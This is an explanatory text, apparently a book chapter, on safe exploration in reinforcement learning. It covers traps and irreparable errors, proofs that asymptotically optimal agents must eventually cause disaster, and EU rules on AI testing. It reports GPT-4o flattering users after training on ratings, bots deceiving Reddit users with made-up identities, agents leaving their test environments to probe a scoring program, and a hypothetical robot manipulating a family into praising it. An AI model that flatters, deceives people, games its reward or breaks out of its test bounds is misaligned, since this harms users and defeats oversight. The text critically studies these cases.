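A trap is an error that nobody can adequately repair. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. Nobody can unbreak a mug, but a new one is usually just as good. If the family's grandmother made the mug, no replacement will do. The two accidents look identical, and only the family's values make the second one irreparable. An agent that doesn't yet know those values can't work out from physics alone where the traps are.

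How long a repair takes also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns nothing for 69 steps loses half of the reward it could have had, even if everything then returns to normal. If a family keeps a robot for five years, a mistake that takes six years to fix is effectively permanent for them.

### Two unmarked buttons

Suppose an agent has to press one of two unmarked buttons. One gives it a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other gives it 0 forever, and it can't change its choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this example to a 2005 book by Hutter. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

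In one possible world the left button is the good one, and in a second world the right button is. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent fails with probability at least 1/2. Its expected regret there after m steps is at least m/2, so its average expected loss per step never falls below 1/2.

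A cleverer agent does no better, because the two worlds look exactly the same until the agent presses a button. Thinking longer can change p, but it can't make p depend on which world the agent is in. The agent finds out which button is which as soon as it presses one, but by then it can no longer use the answer. In the earlier example with imperceptible rewards, it never found out.

Any information the agent gets before choosing helps. With a clue that is right 90% of the time in either world, it can follow the clue and fail only 10% of the time. A household robot that has to burn one of two sealed boxes, one full of trash and the other full of photographs, faces the full problem only if it can't find out which is which by looking, reading or asking.

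### What the usual guarantees assume

The bounds on regret and sample complexity avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover. In the simplest case, as in the formula that gave 80 million episodes, the task restarts after every episode. That is realistic for a video game but not for medical treatment, because a patient who dies cannot be revived for the next episode.

For tasks that never restart, theorists usually assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other if it acts suitably. Many papers call such environments *ergodic*, although the exact definition varies. The length of the way back then enters the bounds. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the regret after m steps in the hardest cases is at least of the order of

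√(SAdm),

where S and A count situations and actions as before, and d, the diameter, is the average time the quickest route takes between the two situations that are hardest to connect. If the way back takes 100 times as long, the bound is ten times as large. If there is a trap, d is infinite and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

The same work gives a more general condition, *recoverability*. Imagine one agent that acts as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy, and another that has followed the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards shrinks to zero as the time before the switch grows. The Heaven or Hell problem is not recoverable, because the difference stays at 1.

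Researchers can also compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. The count of bad steps, which barely rose when a house burned down, works this way. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) concedes that, by this standard, an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately went to an inescapable "hell". *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions this flaw as one reason researchers usually assume that environments are ergodic.

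Research on safe exploration often still assumes, in part, that mistakes can be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes results for agents without outside help. These results assume that the agent knows a safe policy beforehand, restarts from time to time, and observes how much harm it does. Plaut adds that such work typically limits the harm a single step can cause. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but a robot in a home doesn't restart and may not notice that it has hurt someone.

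An algorithm built on a slightly wrong assumption about random noise often performs only slightly worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that wrongly assuming ergodicity, meaning that every mistake can be undone, is more dangerous because algorithms that assume it disregard catastrophic failure.

### An agent that must try everything

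Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop the assumption and ask what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. The guarantee covers every environment, with or without traps, whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

To state this exactly, let V* be the highest expected reward still available to the agent at time t, and V the expected reward under its own policy. Both are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class and with probability 1,

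V* − V → 0 as t → ∞.

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. The agent can therefore keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends on them also goes to zero.

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than low regret. An agent with low regret has to do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as is still possible. Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues show that even agents that meet the weaker standard come to ruin if the environment is hard enough.

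An environment is "hard enough" if no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving nearly the maximum reward all the time. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, for example every other day. Nearly every real environment presumably satisfies the assumption.

The proof first shows that the agent has to try every plan in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the situation is a morning in the kitchen and the plan is to poke a fork into the toaster. The agent tries this three times, gets a shock each time, and never does it again. A second world could be exactly like the real one, except that the fourth attempt brings perfect reward forever. This world is absurd, but a program could simulate it if a program could simulate the real one, so the guarantee covers it too.

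The two worlds look the same until the fourth attempt, so the agent behaves the same in both and never makes that attempt in either. In the second world it passes up perfect reward every morning, and its prospects stay a fixed margin below that, which violates the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts. An agent that meets the strong standard must therefore repeat every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

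As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on flying all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and jump again if it survived.

The second part of the proof concerns events the agent could bring about. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is some plan of fixed length that would cause it with at least some fixed probability ε whenever a certain recurring situation arises. The agent tries every plan again and again, including this one, so its chance of avoiding the event through n separate attempts is at most

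(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the event has not yet happened is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Since the attempts never stop, the event is certain to happen eventually, unless it stops being accessible.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose every realistic means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. An agent acting freely in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state, since even a pen gives a person such a means. For the weak version of the standard, they prove nearly the same result, except that opportunities for self-destruction may continue as long as they become rare enough.

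The theorem applies to any event, not only to the agent's destruction. If an asymptotically optimal household robot could burn the house down with the family inside, it will eventually do so unless the opportunity disappears first. Amodei and colleagues worried that the office robot might put its mop in an electrical outlet because it explored badly, but asymptotic optimality would require it to do this as part of exploring properly.

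But the theorem sets no time limit, so the disaster could be a million years away, long after anyone has switched the robot off. The opportunity for it may also disappear harmlessly, for example if the family locks away the matches. And the result depends on a guarantee that covers absurd worlds as well as plausible ones, which designers don't have to demand. *AIXIjs* (2017) had already recommended taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because, in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can achieve it only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into one. Cohen and colleagues give up asymptotic optimality as a goal and propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor.

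### Playing the odds

A designer could require good performance only on average, over a list of possible worlds weighted by how likely each one is. This weighted list is called a prior. A prior is *learnable* if some agent's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows from the start which world is the real one, approaches zero as the horizon grows.

A prior that contains traps is generally not learnable. With even odds between the two worlds of the Heaven or Hell problem, every agent loses half the available reward on average, however long the horizon. If the left button is nine times as likely to be the good one, the agent should press it, but it still loses a tenth of the reward on average. Since no agent can approach the performance of one that knows which world it is in, the natural remaining standard is the highest expected reward that the prior allows. An agent that achieves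 this is *Bayes-optimal*.

Some priors with traps are still learnable. If the buttons have labels on the back, and turning one over takes one step, the agent loses one point in total instead of half of all available points. Traps make safe learning impossible only when the agent can't locate them without risking falling in.

Whether a prior counts as learnable also depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside the world decides which button is good. Then there is only one possible world, and a better-informed rival who knows everything about it except how the coin will land also fails half the time. The agent therefore has no regret, although its chances are the same as before. Readers of a low-regret guarantee need to know what the rival is assumed to know.

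A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything, and it may eventually stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example that can be applied to a robot choosing between two coffee machines. The first machine always earns half a point. The second earns 1 point if it works and nothing if it is broken. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the second machine is broken and will never be repaired, a 25% chance that it already works, and a 25% chance that it is broken but will be repaired later. The discount factor is 0.9.

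If the robot never tries the second machine, it averages 0.5 points per step. If it tries the machine once at the start, and goes back to the ordinary one if that fails, it averages

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so it should try. Now suppose that it tries the machine again at step 100 and it is still broken. The chance that anyone will ever repair it is down to 1 in 103. Another attempt is worth at most

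(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The robot does best to give up on the machine for good, and if somebody repairs it later, the robot will never know. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of behavior reasonable, given what happens to agents that never give up.

Finding the Bayes-optimal policy for a given prior can also take far more computation than is practical, even with a short list of small worlds. The policy is only as good as the prior, which the agent may never get a chance to correct.

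### Too frightened to learn

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can go for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the Bayes-optimal action. Since its prior rules out none of these environments, one might expect experience to correct any mistake in it.

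But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so whoever picks the language also picks the prior. Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as standing in the hall and saying good morning. Then they give a large weight to a "hell" world, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever.

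Suppose the agent believes in the hell world with 99% probability and in the normal world with 1%. Departing from the policy earns nothing in the first and at most 1 per step in the second, so on average it is worth at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

If the agent expects more than 0.01 per step from standing in the hall, it will stay there. Its belief will then never change, because it would observe exactly the same things there in either world. In the shoe example, a robot with odds of a million to one against the truth needed only 25 clues to correct itself. This agent's odds are only 99 to 1 against the truth, but it avoids the only action that would give it a clue.

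The agent leaves the hall only if its prospects there become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent has to predict a string of zeros and ones, and its dogma makes it get only every third digit right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. A very short horizon removes the problem, since an agent that cares only about the next reward has no reason to fear an eternity of punishment. A threat of permanent loss can deter an agent more the further ahead it plans.

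Leike and Hutter regard the languages that lead to such priors as unnatural. They also note an exception in ergodic Markov decision processes, where a Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally if its horizon keeps growing, because any loss from exploring is then small compared with future reward. So the result shows that an agent can be paralyzed even if it considers every possibility, but not that a sensibly designed agent will be.

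The fear may also be justified. A robot might refuse to put a mop in an outlet or to open the curtains because it expects a disaster. It is right about the outlet and wrong about the curtains, but because it avoids both actions, it cannot learn this from experience. Like the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem, it has no way to test which fears are justified, so it depends on knowledge it started with or can get from others.

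Leike and Hutter point out that additional exploration would help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it, suggesting Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would soon leave the hall. But a robot that gives a 1% probability to the idea that the family would enjoy a fire will then act on that idea about once in every hundred picks. Another method, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and Leike and Hutter note that it has to take even actions it judges very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to both methods, so using either one to make an agent less fearful brings back the danger of too much exploration.

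### Safe in the limit

Cohen applied similar reasoning to human values in an online post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Suppose an agent understands perfectly what counts as evidence about what people would want on reflection. It can learn almost any set of values, depending on what it observes, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny chance of writing exactly that sequence. So nobody can claim that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

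The agent can still be safe in the limit. Over a long time, the share of bits that cosmic rays flip settles close to its very low average, and a competent learner can allow for errors at that rate. Cohen says he is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he uses them to ask what designers should try to prove if they can't be certain an agent will be safe over its lifetime and safety in the limit is too weak.

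A simple calculation shows how weak it is. Suppose a robot's chance of making a fatal mistake is 1/2 on the first day, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The daily risk falls to zero, so the robot is safe in the limit. But its chance of getting through the first n days is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which is only 1% after 99 days. If the daily risks are the squares of these numbers (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), the robot has about an even chance of never making a fatal mistake. If each of those risks is a hundred times smaller, its chance is better than 99%. All three robots become safe in the limit. The difference between them lies in the sum of all the daily risks, on which a guarantee in the limit sets no bound.

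An agent that learns values is likely to run its greatest risks early, when it knows least. A mistake can also stop it from learning. If a family's robot persuades them to praise whatever it does, it can no longer use their reactions to learn what they want, however much time it has. The robot is then in a trap, even though its reward may be at its highest.

One reader of the post suggested aiming for a PAC guarantee, which theorists can prove for Markov decision processes. This is more useful than a guarantee in the limit because it bounds how long learning takes, but it doesn't rule out a fatal error during learning. Another reply mentioned agents that hand control to a human advisor when they are unsure. Their guarantee holds from the start, provided the advisor never falls into a trap.

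Cosmic rays could make any computer do anything, so they are a weak reason to worry about learning agents in particular. The risk is also small enough that a designer can reasonably ignore it. The post is more persuasive as an argument for requiring a bound on the total chance of disaster, from the first day on.

### Why people mostly survive their curiosity

People explore all their lives, and most come to no great harm. If the theory implies that exploration is so dangerous, it seems incomplete.

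It leaves out the role of parents. A toddler will put almost anything in its mouth, but somebody has usually moved the bleach to a high shelf. The child can explore freely because an adult who already knows the dangers has put them out of reach. This supports giving an agent a mentor rather than letting it explore alone.

It also doesn't explain how people first found out about the bleach and the poisonous mushrooms, without a parent who knew. Humanity as a whole had no one to watch over it, but it plausibly survived because its traps were mostly small. Whoever ate the wrong mushroom died, but the neighbors learned from it, so each life was something like one episode in a much longer course of learning. For most of history, no person or small group could have wiped out the rest of humanity.

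An AI system may not have this protection. If thousands of copies run at once, they can all make the same mistake before any of them learns from it. Humanity's survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because only survivors can cite their own record, and most species that ever lived are extinct.

People don't rely on trial and error alone, either. Nobody tests a theory of nuclear deterrence by starting a war. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer because scientists had worked out what would happen if they didn't. Skeptics point out that governments acted only after some of the damage was apparent, which would be too late for a danger that has to be handled correctly the first time. But both sides agree that thinking beforehand can replace some experiments. The agent in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues can't make that replacement, because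 it must succeed in *every* computable world, including one where the next nuclear war turns out well.

This suggests a safer way to explore. An agent with a good model of its environment can look for situations in which it is unsure how good the result will be but confident that the result won't be permanent. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish is in a similar situation, since she doesn't know whether she will like it but is quite sure it won't poison her. What the agent learns may then show it that further actions are safe. For example, a robot could lift a pillow and a cheap mug before it lifts the vase. The agent treats uncertainty optimistically unless finding out could be ruinous, in which case it treats it pessimistically.

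An agent that explores like this is no longer guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible everywhere, so the theorem does not apply to it. It may never discover that the family would have loved to see the vase in another room, but that seems a small loss. The more serious weakness is that the agent needs a reliable model of permanent harm before it has experienced any. Such a model is easier to get for physical damage, such as a broken vase, than for harm to what people value. Checks of weight and fragility would not distinguish the sacred stone from any other stone, so the robot would be quite sure that moving it was harmless.

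The remaining objection is that real environments may hold few traps. A reply to Cohen's post argues that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. If so, a learner could assume that it can nearly always recover from its mistakes, and its guarantee would hold about as closely as that assumption does. History offers some support. The first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions knew too little to rule out a catastrophe, but their experiments didn't cause one. Physicists seem to have first taken such a possibility seriously during the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By then they knew enough to calculate whether it would.

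Most mistakes can be undone, for reasons an agent could learn about and check. The effects of most actions stay local and fade with time, and other people repair the damage. Relying on these reasons is safer than a general faith that things will turn out well, because they also help identify where mistakes might be permanent. They hold for a robot that rearranges a kitchen, but less well for an agent that runs a power grid, whose mistakes spread quickly and may disable the people who would otherwise repair them. As an agent becomes able to do more, more of the actions open to it have effects that can't be undone, so a record of harmless experiments by weaker systems is poor evidence that a stronger one can safely experiment in the same way.

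## Experimenting where people are affected

An environment is live if actions in it have real effects, even if it contains nothing like a power grid. A chat window, for example, is live when a person reads the replies but not when another program does, and experimenters can be wrong about which is reading them.

A failed test of an alloy wastes a piece of the laboratory's metal, but when an experiment on people fails, any harm usually falls on someone other than the experimenter, often someone who doesn't know about the experiment and so can't leave it. People also change in response to what the experimenter does, which can spoil the measurement. Since nobody can directly observe whether a person is better off, experimenters tend to record something easier, such as words, clicks or ratings.

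All of this happened in three well-known cases. People designed each experiment and software carried it out, so no AI decided for itself what to try.

### Facebook's missing posts

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) reports a test of whether emotions spread through the feed. The experiment ran for one week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 people who used the site in English. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the user opened the feed. In a second group, negative posts were left out in the same way. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

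A program classified a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "not happy" would presumably count. By this test 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative, so the group shown fewer positive posts lost about twice as much of its feed as the group shown fewer negative ones. Each group therefore had its own control group, which lost an equal share of posts picked at random. Without these controls, the researchers could not have separated the effect of a gloomier feed from that of a shorter one.

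When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people.

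The experiment showed that what people see affects what they write. It also counts against the idea that seeing other people's happiness online is depressing. But the researchers wanted to know about moods and measured only words. Someone whose friends all seem miserable may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Kramer and colleagues argue correctly that copying alone can't explain why people wrote more positively when negative posts were hidden, but tact would explain it.

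The participants did not know about this. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy, when they opened an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked at the time of the study, decided that its ethics rules for human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

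The harm was probably small, but the averages don't prove it, because they would hardly move if one person in a thousand had a terrible week.

Records of people's posts could not have replaced Facebook's experiment. Friends' moods tend to go together, but friends also share experiences, such as bad weather or a lost match, and it is hard to tell from the records whether a mood spread between friends or came from a shared experience. But Facebook could have asked for volunteers instead of experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it, and told them that it would alter their feeds at some point, without saying how.

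It would have needed a lot of them. The largest effects were about d = 0.02, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experiment needs roughly

16/d² = 16/0.02² = 40,000

people per group, or 160,000 for all four. Facebook had hundreds of millions of users, so this seems feasible. Volunteers may differ from other users, but that is a modest loss for a question with no urgency.

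### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI trains such models with a mixture of reward signals. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

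OpenAI tested the update before release, and the automated tests looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about another day.

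A bigger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 60% of users approve of a flattering answer and 55% approve of an honest one. Testing ten times as many users would measure that difference more precisely and make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Sample complexity formulas have the same limitation because they take the reward as given.

The timing of the ratings made this worse. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who hears that quitting his job is a brilliant idea can press thumbs-up at once, but he won't know for months whether it was.

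OpenAI learned that this kind of feedback can reward flattery, and that many more people than it had realized were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The harm fell on its users, most of whom had no reason to think they were testing anything. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many acted on bad advice.

In this case, OpenAI could clearly have learned what it needed without experimenting on users. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company didn't need an experiment to find out that flattery was bad. It only had to check whether the model flattered people, which it could have done with invented conversations in which somebody announces a foolish plan. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, let testers' doubts block a launch, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a new version first.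 It also maintains that some problems appear only in real use. That is plausible in general, but OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

Silver and Sutton expect signs of human displeasure to correct an agent's goals, and something like that happened here within a few days. But the ratings in the A/B test had favored the new version. The correction came from staff who examined the model's behavior, judged it to be wrong, and still had the old version to restore.

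### Secret debaters on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, or at least seriously challenges their view, they award its writer a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive language models are, without the knowledge of its members or moderators. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The bots earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments.

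Some of the bots claimed to be people with relevant experience, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers read the comments before posting them to make sure they contained nothing harmful or unethical, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. But checking individual comments does not protect people from a deception that runs through the whole experiment.

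According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. The figure is hard to interpret. The researchers decided not to publish, so no journal has reviewed the result. The bots could also invent whatever life story suited the argument, which an honest member can't do, so part of their success may have come from lying rather than reasoning. And a delta shows only that someone said he had changed his mind, not whether he was right to or still thought so a week later.

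Someone who changed his view of sexual assault because of a survivor's testimony now has a belief based on a made-up person's story. The experiment also affected members who never met a bot, because a real survivor who posts there today is more likely to be doubted. Counting deltas doesn't measure that harm. A forum can't restore trust the way OpenAI could restore the old version of its model in a day.

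Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it gave the lead researcher a warning. It later announced an investigation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and was considering legal action. The experiment harmed the members and gave the public only an unpublished figure.

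The moderators denied that the experiment was necessary. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they point out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Old debates are only a partial substitute, since they can't show how someone would have answered a comment that nobody sent, but volunteers could have shown this. Volunteers might argue differently if they suspected a bot, which matters because the researchers were worried about AI that nobody suspects. Psychologists often deal with this kind of problem by asking participants to agree in advance to some deception and telling them the truth afterwards, and that would have worked here too, at least roughly.

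### When the agents leave the test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested reached real systems outside their test environments. OpenAI described one such case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed others. Both companies paused some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause and a larger training run that the company delayed until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no restart had been reported yet.

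Nobody had meant these environments to be live. It is less clear whether the agents were *exploring*. One way to tell exploring from exploiting is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing if it had already known what it would find. A robot that opens a cupboard to see what is inside is exploring, because it wouldn't bother if it knew. If it breaks into the neighbor's kitchen to take eggs it knows are there, it is exploiting.

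If the agents were exploring, designers can use the usual remedies for exploration, which are to give the agents more knowledge beforehand and limit what they may try. The danger should also shrink as the agents learn. If they were pursuing a goal by means that nobody intended, more knowledge could make things worse, because a better-informed agent finds such means more easily. The designers would then have to change the agents' goal or block those means.

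The evidence doesn't fit neatly into either reading. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Searching for that information counts as exploration in the technical sense. But the agents were presumably seeking it to score better, and it had nothing to do with what people value. The second reading therefore seems more useful for designers.

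### How often experiments do harm

These cases don't show how common such harm is. They became known because something went wrong or somebody objected. Internet companies run A/B tests constantly, and trivial ones, such as changing the color of a button, go unreported. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of experiments drawn up before the results were known.

They would also need to know what would have happened without the experiment. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, so the participants exchanged one filtered feed for another. If OpenAI had skipped its A/B test and released the update anyway, its users would have received the same flattery. Often the alternative to testing a change on a few people is to impose it untested on everyone, which people tend to object to less even though it exposes more of them. This is a good reason to run tests,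 but a much weaker reason to keep them secret.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI on people before it goes on sale. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and cars.

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox", in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with the authorities. A sandbox may include supervised tests in real conditions. The authorities can stop a test, and the company remains liable for any damage to third parties.

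Article 60, in the text that the Council of the EU published in 2024, covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. The company needs a test plan and the approval of the national authority, which it can usually assume if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Qualified people have to oversee the test. The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it gives notice and explains why. A year is far too short for learning from scratch, since the robot that had to learn 20 separate household customs needed about eight years.

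Participants must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to tell them beforehand, in clear terms, what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and they can have their personal data deleted. The only exception is for law enforcement tests that would be impossible if participants were asked for consent, and these tests must not have any negative effect on the people in them.

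The Act also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". This condition covers the system's outputs but not their consequences. An employer can ignore a program's advice to reject an applicant and interview her. But if a program advises a patient to stop taking her medicine, and she does, withdrawing the advice a week later may not help her. A company could plausibly argue that it had met the condition because she was free to disregard the advice, even if she could still be in a trap.

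Lawmakers amended these rules in 2026. The changes came into force on July 27, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the new testing provisions apply from August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Member states now have until August 2, 2027 to open their sandboxes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

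The amendments widen the range of systems that companies may test on people. Article 60 now includes the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests of the products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, to check that they meet the Act's requirements. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carries over consent, the time limits and the right to withdraw, but omits the requirement that decisions be reversible. This is understandable, because a turn made by a car can't be undone. But the same law moved machinery, which includes many robots, from Section A to Section B. The requirement is therefore missing for these robots too, although it would matter a good deal because their mistakes are often physical.

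Article 60 would probably not have protected anyone in the three cases, because ChatGPT was already on the market and neither a news feed nor a debating bot is clearly on the list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 applies only to systems not yet on sale, which also matters for an AI meant to keep learning. Once a family has bought its robot, anything the robot tries out in their home is ordinary use rather than a test, so Article 60 no longer requires it to stop after a year or ask anyone's consent.

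## Limiting exploration by constraints, fallbacks and abstaining

Designers can build limits on what a household robot may try into the robot itself, even where no law sets any. Researchers have developed many methods for this and call nearly all of them "safe", but the methods differ in what they guarantee.

### Three kinds of promise

The most common promise is low expected harm per episode. Besides the reward, the designer writes down a cost for each step, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget d for the whole episode. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

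J(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and E stands for the average over everything that happens by chance. Many algorithms meet this limit only once they have finished learning. For safe exploration, every policy the agent tries along the way has to meet it too.

A stricter promise covers every single step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must keep

cₜ ≤ m for every t,

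where m is the highest cost the designer will accept at one step. To keep this promise, the agent has to choose from a *safe set*, which contains only the actions that it has good reason to think are within the limit in its present situation.

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a third kind of promise in 2012, which is that the agent can always go back. Whenever it stops exploring, there must be some policy it could follow for which

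P(the agent returns to its starting point) ≥ 1 − δ.

This rules out traps directly, without any cost function.

Suppose a hospital robot carries hot soup through a crowded waiting room four times a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of scalding someone on each trip. A scalding costs 1, and the budget is 0.005 per day. The expected daily cost is 0.004, which is within budget, so the robot keeps the first promise every day. But over three years it has a nearly 99% chance of scalding at least one person, and each scalding breaks a stepwise limit of zero. The robot still keeps the promise of return, because it can always roll back to the kitchen afterwards. A robot that permanently shuts itself in a storeroom breaks the promise of return without hurting anyone.

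A limit on average harm is reasonable for scratched furniture, because the hospital can set money aside for repairs, but it is much less reassuring for irreparable harm. Still, most of the recent methods with proofs guarantee only low expected harm per episode.

### How a safe set grows

Many of these methods descend from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt starts from a setting known to be safe and assumes that similar settings have similar effects. It then works out how bad each untried setting could be and tries only those whose worst case is acceptable.

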